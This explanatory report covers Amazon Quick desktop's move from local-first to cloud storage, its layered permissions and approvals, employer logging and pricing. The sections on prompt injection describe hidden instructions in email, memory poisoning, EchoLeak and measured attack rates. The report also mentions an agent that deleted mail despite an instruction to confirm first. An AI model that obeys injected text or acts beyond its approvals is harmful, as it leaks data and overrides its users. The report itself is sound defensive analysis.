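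AWS called the preview "local-first". According to the 30 May version of AWS's *Security, privacy, and architecture*, the agent runtime was a program on the user's computer that called the tools and ran the scheduled agents there. One folder on the disk held the conversations, the knowledge graph, the memories, the documents Quick had produced and the tokens for connected services. A service such as Slack issues a token when someone signs in, so that Quick can get in later without the password. According to the 1 May version of AWS's *Connecting your data sources*, the search indexes of the user's folders were also on the computer.

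Under this design, Ruth's morning briefing would have run at seven only if her laptop was on and Quick was open. AWS explained in June that a missed agent did not run until its next scheduled time. If Ruth's laptop had still been in her bag at seven on Monday, the briefing would not have run until Tuesday, even if she had opened the laptop at half past eight.

However, the preview's AI model was always in the cloud, so whenever Ruth asked about a contract, the app had to send the model the text it needed. AWS's claim that files and conversations "stay on your computer" could only refer to where Quick stored them. The knowledge graph was an exception. AWS said in June that Quick stored it on the user's machine but also backed it up to the user's AWS account, so that it would be available on other devices.

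### When the change came

By 13 July, AWS had removed "local-first" from its *Security, privacy, and architecture* documentation. The new text listed settings, temporary data and tokens as things the computer had to store, but no longer gave a location for conversations or the graph.

The software seems to have changed after the wording did. On 30 August, AWS's *Troubleshooting* still described scheduled tasks as running on users' computers. It also warned that deleting Quick's folder would delete users' conversations, graph and memory.

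Two consultants, Kramskoy and Gao (2026), found the same thing on their own disks. *You Switched to Amazon Quick Enterprise* describes how Kramskoy's history seemed to vanish after a move from a personal plan to a company one. Quick had created a new, empty folder for the new sign-in and left the old one in place. Copying the old contents into the new folder restored the conversations, agents, graph and memories, but Kramskoy had to reconnect services such as Slack by hand. The article appeared on 31 August, nine days before the release.

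On 9 September AWS announced that agents "no longer stop when you step away", and in a separate notice it tied the new behavior to "this release". The agents therefore probably moved to the cloud with the release, though some customers may have had the new version earlier. It is less certain when the stored data moved. Quick synced between laptop and phone in September, which suggests the data was stored centrally by then. By 14 November, a new version of AWS's *What is Amazon Quick on desktop?* stated that Quick kept this data in the account.

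| Part of Quick | 30 May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Amazon's cloud | Amazon's cloud |
| Agent runtime | The user's computer | Amazon's cloud |
| Conversations and memory | The user's computer | The Quick account |
| Knowledge graph | The user's computer, with a backup in AWS by June | The Quick account |
| Search index of local folders | The user's computer | The Quick account |
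| Tokens for services such as Slack | The user's computer | A token vault in the Quick account |

A Quick account is the customer's own area within the service that AWS runs. AWS announced what users gained from the move, but neither September notice mentions that the runtime used to be on the laptop or that conversations and memories would now be in the account. The notices also don't explain what happened to the data already on preview users' disks. Amazon's updated launch article still describes Quick as something that "lives on your laptop". A company that approved the preview because it was local-first should review that decision.

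### One request, step by step

Suppose Ruth types, "What did we tell Dana about support?" AWS set out the path of such a request in its guide for administrators of 23 November:

1. The desktop app sends the question and any attachments to Quick over an encrypted connection, together with a token that proves the request comes from Ruth.
2. The agent runtime gives the question to an AI model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running such models. The model might decide that it needs to search Ruth's Outlook mail.
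3. Before the search runs, Quick checks that the administrator, the owner of the Outlook connector and Ruth herself all permit it. Quick makes this check for every tool call.
4. The runtime saves the conversation in encrypted form, including the question, the answer, the tool calls and the citations.
5. Quick sends the answer back to the app.

The Outlook search goes directly from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's, without passing through Ruth's laptop, and uses a token from the vault in the Quick account. The new design required moving the tokens there because an agent can't read Ruth's mail with a token stored on a sleeping laptop.

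If the answer is in a proposal on Ruth's disk, the runtime sends a request over the connection that the app opened earlier, and the app reads the file and returns the text. Only the app can open this connection, so once Ruth closes the laptop and the connection drops, the agent in the cloud can't reach her disk.

Each user has a separate runtime environment, and AWS runs each session in its own microVM, a small virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with its own memory and operating system. MicroVMs share physical hardware, but each one should keep faulty or malicious code from reaching other sessions, including those of other companies. Any program that Quick writes for a calculation also runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off area) with no network access.

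This isolation doesn't limit what an agent can do with the access it already has. An agent that followed a hidden instruction in an email could still use Ruth's mail and CRM from inside its microVM, as far as her permissions allowed.

### What can finish overnight

Dotson reported in September that shutting a laptop doesn't stop Quick's agents. That is true of many jobs, but AWS makes an exception for any run that needs a tool on the user's machine. Here is how some of Ruth's jobs would divide:

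| Job | Tool it needs | Can it run with the laptop closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the morning briefing from Outlook and Salesforce | Cloud connectors | Yes |
| Look up news about Dana's company | Web search | Yes |
| Collect prices from a public website | A browser that AWS runs in its cloud, in preview in November | Yes |
| Download a report from a supplier's portal through Ruth's own browser | Browser automation on the laptop | No |
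| Update a spreadsheet in a folder on the laptop | Local folder access | No |
| Query a price database through a program on the laptop | Local connector | No |
| Repair a small sales tool with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant | Coding agent | No |

Ruth can change some jobs so that they keep running after she closes the laptop. If she keeps the spreadsheet in OneDrive, for example, an agent can reach it through the cloud connector. For jobs that need the laptop itself, she can leave it awake and connected.

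If Ruth has let Quick index her proposals folder, an agent can probably search the index overnight, because it is stored in her Quick account. The agent might find an old version of a proposal if she edited it just before closing the laptop. It would have to wait until her laptop is open again to change the original file.

Whether a connector works after the laptop is closed also depends on how someone adds it. A company might run an MCP server for its price database around the clock in a data center. According to the 23 November version of AWS's *Connectors*, if Ruth adds this server herself in the desktop app, it counts as a local connector and works only while her laptop is on. If the server's owner sets it up as a cloud connector, Quick can use it at any hour.

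A routine might need both kinds of tool. Suppose Ruth's briefing also uses a discount table stored on her laptop. She should split the briefing in two, so that the part that needs only mail and CRM data can run while the laptop is closed.

Some overnight jobs will also stop because they need the user's approval. According to the 25 November version of AWS's *System tools*, Quick asks the user before each action that changes something, unless the user has chosen otherwise, and this applies to scheduled agents too. An agent could spend the night finding customers who have gone quiet and drafting reminders to them, but under the default settings it would need Ruth's approval to send any. A job that needs three approvals in a row could take three nights if Ruth is asleep for each request. In Amazon's own example of background work, a person gives an agent more input from a phone on the way home.

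Ruth doesn't have to schedule a job in advance. According to AWS's *Working with chat*, by mid-November she could press a key to send a running task to the background, or type "/goal" before a request to have Quick keep working until it judged the job complete. Quick also checks its own work before it delivers the result, but Ruth should still check it herself, since the same system did the work and the checking.

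As of 1 December, AWS also limited each user to 20 scheduled tasks, each running at most once every 15 minutes, according to AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon QuickSight Service Limits*, a third-party copy of AWS's quotas.

### What users gain and give up

By November, Ruth could use the same conversations, memories and graph on any device, including in the browser. In August, she could have lost months of conversations if her laptop's disk had failed, but now she could sign in on a new machine and find them there.

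In return, Amazon's cloud stores much more about Ruth. According to AWS Fundamentals, Quick keeps conversations for 365 days, or 750 if the user pins them or puts them in a folder. The account can also hold up to two gigabytes of memory and graph data per user, a limit that appears to come from the same source. An intruder who got into her account would find all this in one place, organized by customer and project.

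For most companies, this probably increases risk modestly. Ruth's mail is already in Microsoft's cloud and her customer records are in Salesforce's, so AWS becomes one more company that holds copies. Laptops aren't especially safe either, since people lose them.

The change matters more for files that someone deliberately kept off the cloud, such as a lawyer's notes on a pending lawsuit. Users can give Quick access to a folder without indexing it, and AWS says this doesn't upload the files. But when Quick reads a file to answer a question, the text has to reach the model. Quick then saves the answer and the tool calls with the conversation, so passages from the file may end up in the account. The only sure way to keep such a file out of Amazon's cloud is to store it outside the folders Quick can read.

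### Does the data stay "in your environment"?

In its September launch article, AWS told companies that "your data stays in your environment". If "your environment" means the company's own computers and network, this is false according to AWS's documentation, because the conversations, memory, graph and indexed files are in a service that AWS runs. In its November guide, AWS makes the customer responsible for the device and itself responsible for the Quick service.

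The phrase is more accurate if it means the customer's Quick account. AWS encrypts each user's data there and keeps it separate, and customers can supply the encryption key for some types of data. AWS also says that it doesn't use conversations or files to train AI models. These protections are useful, but a buyer could easily think the phrase means more. Dotson, for example, reports that company data stays "within firewalls".

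AWS says in its 23 November guide that the model and web search can run outside the AWS region a company chose for its account. A company in Munich might choose Frankfurt and still have a model in another region process its prompts. *Security, privacy, and architecture of Amazon Quick on desktop*, a 14 November page on AWS's China site, describes the same design but omits that statement, so a company with strict rules about location should ask AWS which regions apply to it. Web searches also leave from Amazon's network, so the company's own firewall and filters can't inspect them.

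Some data stays on the laptop, where Quick protects it less well than in the cloud. The app's folder holds settings, logs, browser session data and cached content such as previews of files the user has opened. AWS says that the app doesn't encrypt this folder and that any program running under the same user login can read it. AWS tells companies to turn on full-disk encryption, through FileVault on a Mac or BitLocker on Windows. Full-disk encryption protects the folder if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off, but not if Ruth opens an attachment containing malware while she is signed in.

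The app keeps its own sign-in tokens in the operating system's protected store. It puts passwords and keys for local connectors there only if the user marks them as secret; otherwise, it saves them as plain text. Signing out or uninstalling Quick doesn't remove everything, so an IT department should wipe a departing employee's laptop before someone else uses it.

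## Who controls what Quick may do, and what can still go wrong?

Three parties decide what Quick may do for an employee: the company's administrator, the connector's owner, and the employee. According to AWS's November 2026 guide for administrators, Quick checks their settings in that order before each tool call, and each party can only narrow what the one before allows. If the administrator bars Ruth from using Outlook through Quick, neither the connector's owner nor Ruth can restore her access. Outlook then does its own check and may refuse a request that all three have permitted.

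These settings limit the kinds of action Quick can take, but they don't check whether an email is going to the right person, or whether the idea to send it came from Ruth or from text a stranger hid in a message.

### How a follow-up email gets permission to leave

Suppose Ruth has just met Dana and asks Quick to send Dana a follow-up email with the revised price. Quick has written the email and now needs to use the Outlook connector's send action.

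The administrator controls Ruth's access through her custom permissions profile. In August 2026, according to AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*, an administrator could decide separately who may create, share and use a connector. Ruth's profile has to let her use the Outlook connector.

The connector's owner decides who can use it and gives each action one of three settings: Let users choose, Always ask, or Disabled. AWS's *Amazon Quick adds new tool settings and Model Context Protocol (MCP) sync* (2026) introduced these settings in September. In Classmethod's *[Update] I tried out Amazon Q's new support for per-tool enabling* (2026), the consultancy tried them with a connector to AWS's documentation. Quick found five read-only tools and offered a separate menu for each. An owner could therefore let Quick read mail but not send it.

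If the owner leaves the choice to users, Ruth can pick Always Allow, Ask Each Time or Always Deny. The settings combine like this for her email:

| Administrator | Connector owner | Ruth | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the connector | Any setting | Any setting | Quick can't use Outlook |
| Allows it | Disabled | Any setting | Quick can draft the email but not send it |
| Allows it | Always ask | Always Allow | Quick still asks Ruth |
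| Allows it | Let users choose | Ask Each Time | Quick asks Ruth |
| Allows it | Let users choose | Always Allow | Quick sends the email without asking |

Outlook separately checks whether an action is allowed, using either Ruth's identity or the connector's own credential. If Quick signs in as Ruth, Outlook can block it from sending from a shared mailbox she has no right to use. If the connector uses its own credential, Outlook applies the connector's rights, which may be broader than hers.

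According to AWS, Quick also stores Ruth's choice and applies it whenever an agent acts for her, including on a schedule. If she picks Always Allow because she is tired of confirming notes to colleagues, an agent that drafts reminders to quiet customers could start sending them that night without asking her. The choice applies to the send operation, and AWS describes no separate choice for mail that leaves the company.

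AWS's advice to software designers is stricter. Cloudscape (2025), AWS's design system for web applications, recommends explicitly asking users to approve or reject a single consequential action, and adding an extra confirmation if the action is irreversible. Ruth can't take back a price once Dana has read it, yet Always Allow removes even the ordinary prompt. AWS promised users in its September launch article that "Every decision stays yours while Quick handles the rest," but this is true of each email only while the prompts are on.

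Ruth can also limit which tools and connectors a scheduled agent uses. According to AWS's *Mission Control*, a guide from November, each routine can use only those on its list. A routine that only drafts reminders doesn't need a tool for sending them.

The September update included MCP sync, which updates a connector when an outside server adds tools or changes their descriptions. For example, a CRM vendor might add a "delete customer" tool alongside "update customer". AWS does not say which setting a newly synced tool receives, so the connector's owner should check after each sync. AWS also leaves customers to judge whether an outside server is trustworthy and how its tools behave.

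The browser version may handle approvals differently from the desktop app. At the end of August, AWS said that actions people requested in the browser ran immediately, without confirmation. The new consent settings for connectors may have changed this. A company that relies on approvals should test both versions with a harmless email.

### New features and "Deny by Default"

AWS often adds AI features to Quick, and everyone gets each new one on its release day unless an administrator acts. AWS's *Deny by Default* explains how to prevent this with the setting that AWS added in August. The administrator restricts the whole category of AI features in a permissions profile, then lists the exceptions.

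The restriction also covers existing features. An administrator who turns it on without listing chat as an exception would take chat away from everyone with that profile, which is presumably why AWS recommends trying it in a test account.

A company can also leave gaps in its restrictions by accident. When several profiles apply to one person, Quick uses only the most specific one. Suppose Ruth's employer denies new AI features across the account, but an analyst there still has a personal profile from an old project that allows everything. The analyst gets each new feature as soon as it is released. Updating a profile from the command line can also create a gap, because the update replaces the entire profile. If an administrator adds one permission but leaves out the Deny by Default setting, the update removes that setting.

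Custom permissions also require an Enterprise subscription. If Ruth had signed up for the Free plan on her own, her employer would be unable to assign her a permissions profile, though it might still be able to stop Quick from connecting to the company's Outlook or Salesforce accounts.

Companies rely heavily on these profiles because AWS's usual access policies don't control which AI features a person can use inside Quick. In early 2026, the profiles failed to block chat agents. According to Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026), Jason Kao, the founder of the security firm Fog Security, blocked all chat agents for everyone in a test account, but an ordinary user could still get a normal answer from one. Kao reported the flaw on 4 March, and AWS finished fixing it in every region on 12 March.

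The flaw did not let one company reach another's account, and AWS later said no customer data had been at risk. AWS rated its severity as "none", published no advisory and did not tell customers. Kao objected that administrators had been unable to enforce a restriction they relied on, and compared it to AWS calling a door locked when it was only closed. The flaw was probably minor for most companies, but the rating of "none" is hard to defend because the access control did not restrict access. A bank that had told its regulator that employees could not use these agents would have been wrong, and would have wanted to know.

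AWS did publish a bulletin about a different flaw on 4 August. *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) concerns the harness in Bedrock AgentCore, the platform on which Quick's agent runtime also runs. The flaw could let a signed-in user run an agent's tools while bypassing the model and its security controls. AWS describes it as a problem in the harness, not in Quick. The possible damage was limited to what the agent's tools could do, which is a good reason to give agents few tools.

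### When nobody is there to approve

Scheduled routines keep the controls described above, including the wait for Ruth's approval.

Automated workflows, which a company builds in Quick Automate, are riskier. According to AWS, they sign in with a service-level credential that belongs to the workflow's connection rather than to an employee. A workflow can reach whatever that credential permits, regardless of who built the workflow.

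| | A request in desktop chat | A scheduled routine | An automated workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits its access | Ruth's permissions | Ruth's permissions and the routine's list of tools | The service-level credential |
| Is anyone watching? | Ruth | Not necessarily | No |
| Can a person approve an action? | Yes, if the settings require it | Yes, and the run waits | Only if the builder adds a review step |

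Suppose Ruth can open the records of only her own 12 customers, and she helps build a workflow that emails an offer to any customer whose contract expires within 60 days. If the workflow's credential covers all 4,000 customers in the CRM, a mistake in the date rule could send offers to customers who aren't hers. The same mistake in a request made under her own permissions could affect at most 12 customers. The safest remedy is a narrower credential, because it limits the damage even when nobody is monitoring the workflow.

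The builder can also add a review step, which pauses the workflow until a person responds. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop task center* describes how this worked in August. Each task has an assignee, a due date and a severity, and reviewers can see which tasks are overdue. In a form task, the reviewer fills in fields and presses Submit. In a chat task, an AI agent asks the reviewer questions and closes the task once it has enough information. A form seems better for approving a price because the reviewer, not the agent, decides when the review is finished.

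These steps are optional. AWS says that sharing an agent also needs no approval unless an administrator creates a policy that requires it. Without such a policy, Ruth could share a badly written agent with colleagues before anyone else had looked at it.

Glean, a rival AI assistant for work, makes a similar choice. It runs scheduled agents from start to finish without asking for confirmation each time, and tells companies to control who may publish agents and which tools can run unattended. Running an agent unattended is reasonable for a morning briefing, where the worst outcome is a poor summary, but it requires much more care when the agent can write to customers.

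### What "private" means

An employer can read what its staff type into Quick, including in chats that Quick labels private. To do this, the employer must first set up logs, which record only later conversations.

According to AWS's *Monitoring Amazon Quick using CloudWatch Logs*, each log record in August contained the user's identity, the message, Quick's reply, the names of any attached files and the sources Quick cited. AWS confirmed in November that these logs include incognito conversations.

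The desktop app describes an incognito chat as private, and AWS says Quick does not save it to the user's history. AWS says that in Private Mode, a similar setting, Quick also doesn't learn from the conversation. Both descriptions are about what Quick keeps for the user. If Ruth opens an incognito chat on a work account to ask how to negotiate a job offer from a competitor, the chat won't appear in her list of conversations, but someone at her company who can read the logs may find both the question and the answer.

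In its September launch article, AWS told companies that conversations "remain private, and everything is auditable". Both can be true only if "private" means private from colleagues and outsiders but not from the employer. Employees could easily think it means their employer can't see their conversations either. Employer access isn't unusual. Anthropic lets owners of its Team and Enterprise accounts export data that includes incognito chats, and says so on the feature's help page.

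Employers have good reasons to keep such logs, for example to find out how a confidential price reached a customer. They should also tell staff that the logs include incognito chats, and limit who can read them. AWS warns that the logs may contain sensitive personal data and offers ways to filter or mask it.

The logs also have gaps. Chat logs record what Ruth and Quick wrote, but not the contents of the documents Quick retrieved. CloudTrail, AWS's record of activity in an account, includes connector actions only if the company turns on an extra category of logging, data events. Without data events, the chat log might show Ruth asking Quick to send an email, but the company would have to check Outlook to confirm that it was sent.

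Administrators also can't see in Quick which local connectors an employee adds; they can only allow or forbid them. These connectors link Quick to programs on the employee's own computer and run with that employee's rights. Ruth's employer could read her incognito question about a job offer but not know that she had connected Quick to an unapproved program. A company that needs to know exactly which systems Quick reaches should forbid local connectors and set up cloud connectors instead.

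### How an email could give Quick instructions

In its August guide, AWS says that an assistant can act on a prompt injection, such as a hidden line asking for Ruth's price list, only if two conditions hold at the same time:

1. It can read content from outside the company's trust boundary, meaning the sources the company considers safe and controls.
2. It can take a consequential action.

A company can reduce the risk by limiting either what the assistant reads or what it can do. An assistant that reads only the company's approved handbook is unlikely to come across a stranger's instructions, even if it can send mail. If it reads every email but can't act, the worst it can do is mislead Ruth.

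The Activity Feed meets the first condition because it is designed to read incoming messages, and anyone who knows Ruth's address can send her one. Known senders aren't always safe either, because an attacker may have taken over Dana's account, or Dana may forward a message without noticing text hidden in it. If the company removed outside mail from the feed, Ruth would lose the customer messages she uses it for.

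Even without a consequential action, a hidden instruction could do some damage within the feed by leading the agent to mark a worthless message as Important, leave a complaint out of a summary, or put a false statement in a draft reply. Ruth would then have to notice the problem. The danger increases when she approves the draft, or when an agent that reads the same mail has her permission to act without asking.

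Information can still leave Quick when the send action is blocked. AWS counts a web search among the actions with outside effects, because the search query carries text out of Quick. An administrator can turn off web search, but then Ruth couldn't ask for news about a customer.

Unattended workflows make the second condition worse, because a service-level credential may have far more access than one employee does. For example, a workflow might read customers' replies to renewal offers and update the CRM. If one reply contained a hidden instruction and the model followed it, the workflow could change other customers' records. The company could instead use one workflow to read the replies and propose changes for a person to approve, and another to update the CRM using only the approved values.

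Security specialists outside the Quick team give similar advice. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance, written with three AWS specialists, that warns against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outside the company in one agent. Quick has all three once Ruth connects her mail and CRM and allows it to send. A salesperson can't do much with an assistant that lacks any one of them, so most companies will have to manage this risk instead of avoiding it.

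Deleting the malicious email may not be enough. AWS warns that what Quick keeps in its memory and knowledge graph can influence later actions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this kind of risk on Amazon Bedrock agents, not on Quick. It planted instructions in an agent's memory, and they persisted and affected later conversations. Unit 42 attributed this to the general problem of prompt injection, not to a flaw in Bedrock. After a suspected attack, Ruth would be wise to check what Quick had remembered that day.

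### How well do the defenses work?

Quick has several defenses against prompt injection. According to AWS's *AI guardrails in Amazon Quick*, in August automatic checks screened users' requests for attacks, and the model had instructions to resist attempts to override its safety settings. But a hidden instruction usually arrives in an email or document, not in the user's request. Ruth might only ask Quick to "summarize my new mail", and the guide does not explain whether the screening also covers the mail itself. The guide is also about the browser version, while the feed is mainly a desktop and phone feature.

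Administrators can add up to 50 blocked words and phrases, but these do little to prevent prompt injection. Quick looks for exact matches, so an attacker can avoid them by rewording the instruction. The list also applied only in the browser.

AWS acknowledges that screening reduces the risk but doesn't replace careful configuration, and that Quick doesn't require a person to review every action. It also says that logs show what happened only after the event and don't include real-time alerts, though a company can set up alarms separately. In Ruth's case, a log could help her employer find out how the price list got out, but it couldn't undo the leak.

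Tests of other assistants give some idea of how often attacks succeed. In August 2025, Anthropic reported results for Claude for Chrome, an assistant that operates a web browser and so can use a person's webmail. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of tests without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, before Anthropic added the safeguards, a malicious email led the assistant to delete the user's mail. By that November, Anthropic had reduced the rate to about 1% with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, but said that even this was a meaningful risk.

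These figures don't transfer directly to Quick, which uses different models, tools and safeguards, and newer models may do better. AWS gives no comparable figure in its guide to agent security, so buyers should ask for one. They should also ask whether the testers could adjust their attacks after each failure, as real attackers do.

Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can easily make many attempts. Suppose an attacker sends one message to each of 2,000 employees, and 1% of the messages get past the model's defenses and influence 20 assistants. If 15 of those employees require approval before sending and notice the odd email, the other five assistants could still send it. Approvals would prevent most of the harm in this hypothetical example, but only because employees read the emails they were asked to approve.

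In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a rival assistant for office work. One incoming email could have caused Copilot to leak company data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers. Aim found it before any known attack, but it shows that an assistant from a company with a large security team can meet both of AWS's conditions and fail.

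### Ordinary mistakes

Quick can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Suppose Ruth has two customers with a contact named Dana, and she dictates "send Dana the revised price." Quick sends it to the wrong Dana, who learns what a competitor pays. The administrator, the connector's owner and Outlook all allow the email, because Ruth is allowed to write to both people. Only Ruth can catch the mistake, and she has to check the address as well as the text.

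A wrong recipient is easy for her to miss, particularly on a phone. The text will probably be fine, since Quick wrote it for the right customer, and she may have already approved ten correct emails that day. She could ask Quick to put the recipient's company in the first line of every draft, which would make her much more likely to notice a wrong one.

Unwanted deletions are a known problem with other agents. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, said OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had begun deleting mail from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She thought the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space.

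Yue's instruction was part of the conversation, where the model could lose it. Quick's permission settings are outside the conversation, and Quick checks them before each tool call. If Ruth sets the delete operation to Always Deny, Quick should refuse the call even if the model loses or misinterprets a chat instruction such as "never delete anything". Without that setting, she is relying on the model to follow the instruction.

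Permission settings work less well for changes that are sometimes right. Ruth wants Quick to update the CRM after meetings, so she can't block those updates. If it records a renewal at $48,000 instead of $84,000, nothing is deleted and no error appears, so the wrong figure may reach the quarterly forecast before anyone notices. Requiring approval helps if the prompt shows the old and new values together. A CRM that keeps a history of changes helps more, because someone can restore the right figure.

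A sales team could therefore base each setting on how easily it can fix a mistake. The owner of the Outlook connector could set sending to Always ask and deleting to Disabled, and let users choose the setting for actions such as marking a message as read. Ruth would then spend a few more seconds on each email to a customer. The team could review the settings after a month, once it knew which drafts people were correcting and which prompts they had stopped reading.

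## What does Quick cost?

A company pays $20 a month for each employee on Quick's Professional plan and $40 for each one on the Enterprise plan, plus $250 a month for the account as a whole. AWSInsider (2026) gave the same prices in May, so the September release didn't change them. AWS did increase the amount of agent work they include, and by November it had added two more plans, at $3 and $100. These were the plans on AWS's pricing page of 23 November 2026:

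| Plan | Price per user per month | Agent hours per user per month | Storage per user | Monthly account fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No figure given | 1 GB | None |
| Plus | $20 billed yearly, $25 billed monthly | No figure given | 10 GB | None |
| Max | $100 billed yearly, $125 billed monthly | Five times the usage of Plus | 50 GB | None |
| Essentials | $3 | 1 (3 until 31 January 2027) | 1 GB | $250 |
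| Professional | $20 | 8 | 25 GB | $250 |
| Enterprise | $40 | 18 | 50 GB | $250 |

Free, Plus and Max are for individuals and small teams. Free covers one person and includes chat, research and simple automations. Plus adds shared Spaces and a single bill for up to 300 people. Max is for people who keep running into the limits of Plus. AWS launched it on 3 September, according to its *Introducing Amazon Quick Max* (2026).

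The other three plans require an AWS account and add single sign-on, administrator controls and a view of the company's dashboards. Professional differs from Essentials mainly in its larger allowances. Enterprise also lets people build dashboards and use Quick Automate.

Plus and Professional both cost $20 per person a month, but the account fee makes Professional much more expensive for a small firm. Five people on Professional cost $350 a month, or $70 each, while five on Plus cost $100 a month if they pay yearly. With 500 people, the fee adds only 50 cents each. AWSInsider singled out the fee as the charge smaller organizations should watch for. AWS says the fee pays for hardware it reserves for each customer, and that a company pays only one fee even if its account covers several regions.

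Companies can try Enterprise free for 30 days with up to 25 people. If a company has an AWS account, AWS then starts charging it for Enterprise, which would cost $1,250 a month for all 25 people.

### What counts as an agent hour

Agent hours can differ a lot from the time a user spends with Quick. By November, AWS counted chat, research, automations, document creation and custom apps, on every device. It counts time by the second and stops when Quick is idle, so a user who asks a question and spends ten minutes reading the answer gets those ten minutes free. Opening an old conversation is also free.

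When Quick works on several steps at once, a 15-minute task can use more than 15 minutes of the allowance. The Smart setting uses hours faster than Balanced or Fast, but AWS doesn't publish the rates. Time that Quick spends waiting for another service, such as Salesforce, usually counts toward the allowance too. A buyer therefore can't work out from the price list how many briefings eight hours will produce, and has to find out during the trial.

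Scheduled jobs can use a lot of agent time. Suppose Ruth's morning briefing takes four minutes. Over 21 working days, it would use 1.4 hours of her eight-hour allowance. If she also had an agent scan her new mail every 30 minutes, day and night, and each scan took 30 seconds, the 1,440 scans in a 30-day month would use 12 hours, which is more than her allowance. If the scans ran only during a nine-hour period each working day, they would use a little over three hours a month. AWS says it counts agent activity that the user initiates, but doesn't say whether that includes the feed agent's own regular checks.

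### What happens when the hours run out

Unless an administrator has set a limit, an Enterprise user can keep working after the allowance runs out, and the company pays $3 for each extra hour. On Essentials and Professional, Quick stops unless an administrator has allowed extra hours. According to AWS's early-September guide *Limit profiles*, a user who reached the limit couldn't start new agent work until the next billing cycle, though existing files remained. Ruth's briefing would presumably stop arriving too.

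The Enterprise default is convenient but riskier. If an agent got stuck and kept working from 6 p.m. on Friday to 6 a.m. on Monday, those 60 hours would cost $180 once the allowance was gone. Usage can take up to eight hours to appear in AWS's cost reports, so an administrator might not notice quickly. AWS introduced caps for this reason in August (*Amazon Quick now supports per-user resource limits*, 2026). A company can set one cap for everybody and a higher one for the people who need it.

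Colleagues apparently can't share agent hours. AWS describes storage as pooled across the organization, but it allots agent hours and applies limits per user. Suppose 40 of a company's 400 Professional users need 16 hours a month and the other 360 need two. Together they need 1,360 hours, less than half of the 3,200 in their plans, but the 40 heavy users would still have to buy 320 extra hours for $960.

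For Free, Plus and Max, AWS's *Understanding usage on the Amazon Quick Plus and Max plans* describes a monthly limit and a shorter session limit, which temporarily pauses a user after heavy use. Unused capacity doesn't carry over. Plus and Max users can pay for more usage, but this option is off by default and requires a spending cap. AWS doesn't say how many hours Plus includes, so buyers can't work out how much "five times the usage" gives them on Max.

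### The September increase

On 9 September the monthly allowance rose from 4 to 8 hours on Professional and from 8 to 18 on Enterprise. AWS's older documentation listed separate totals for research and automations. AWS has now combined them, so someone who doesn't use Quick Research can use the whole allowance for other work.

For people who mostly chat, the increase may be worth less than it seems. At the start of September, AWS's list of metered activities included the assistant in the desktop app but not chat in the browser. The November pricing page includes chat on every device. If browser chat was free before, it will now use up some of the new hours.

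### The bill for a company of 500

Suppose a company has 400 people on Professional and 100 on Enterprise:

| | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 400 × $20 | $8,000 |
| Enterprise | 100 × $40 | $4,000 |
| Account fee | | $250 |
| Total | | $12,250 |
| Agent hours before 9 September | 400 × 4 + 100 × 8 | 2,400 |
| Agent hours now | 400 × 8 + 100 × 18 | 5,000 |

That is $147,000 a year before extra charges. If employees used every included hour, each hour would cost the company $2.45, less than the $3 charged for an extra hour. If they used half the included hours, each hour used would cost $4.90.

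The company could save money by moving its lighter users to Essentials. If 200 of the Professional users need no more than an hour a month, moving them would cut the bill by $3,400, to $8,850. At the standard allowance, Essentials with extra hours costs $3 for each hour used, so it is cheaper than Professional for anyone who needs fewer than about six and a half hours. Enterprise is cheaper than Professional with extra hours for anyone who needs about 15 hours or more. These comparisons ignore storage, which could easily reverse them.

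Storage beyond the company's total allowance costs $5 per gigabyte a month. AWS measures the original size of each file, so a slide deck full of photographs counts in full even if it contains only a page of text. This company's allowance is 15,000 GB, which is plenty for ordinary documents. But if somebody connected an old archive that put the company 1,000 GB over its allowance, it would owe another $5,000 a month, more than it pays for all its Enterprise seats.

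For companies that came from QuickSight, AWS has upgraded per-user licenses for viewing dashboards to Essentials, whose extra hours end on 31 January 2027. It has also upgraded their licenses for building dashboards to Enterprise, but only until 31 March 2027.

### How much time a seat has to save

If an hour of Ruth's time costs her employer $60, a $20 seat pays for itself when it saves her 20 minutes a month. An Enterprise seat has to save 40 minutes. The company of 500 has to save an average of 24.5 minutes per person to cover its seats and the account fee.

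That is a very low bar, less than a minute and a half per working day, but it counts only the subscription. Ruth also has to set Quick up, check what it produces and fix its mistakes. With some invented but modest figures, her break-even point looks like this:

| What Ruth has to earn back | Minutes per month |
|---|---|
| Professional seat and her share of the account fee | 20.5 |
| Three hours of setup, spread over a year | 15 |
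| Two minutes of checking on each of 21 working days | 42 |
| One mistake that takes half an hour to put right | 30 |
| Total | 107.5 |

Quick now has to save her about five minutes every working day. The subscription is less than a fifth of the total, so drafts that need less checking would help her more than a discount from AWS.

Unused seats also increase the time each user has to save. If only 300 of the 500 employees use Quick, each of them has to save about 41 minutes a month to cover the subscriptions alone. The $60 is a real gain only if people do something useful with the time. Ruth's salary stays the same, and 20 minutes saved a few seconds at a time may not let her call even one more customer.

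Quick could also affect a salesperson's revenue. If it helps Ruth keep one large customer, it could pay for her seat for decades. Losing Dana's business because the feed buried an email could cost more than all the time Quick ever saved was worth.

### What Microsoft and Google charge

Microsoft 365 Copilot costs large companies $30 per user a month, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*. It is an add-on that requires a qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription, as TechTarget's *How does Microsoft 365 Copilot pricing and licensing work?* explains. One such subscription, E3, rose from $36 to $39 in July, according to Novaknown's *Microsoft's AI Chief Promises Abundance as Microsoft 365 Prices Rise* (2026), so the two together cost $69 per user a month.

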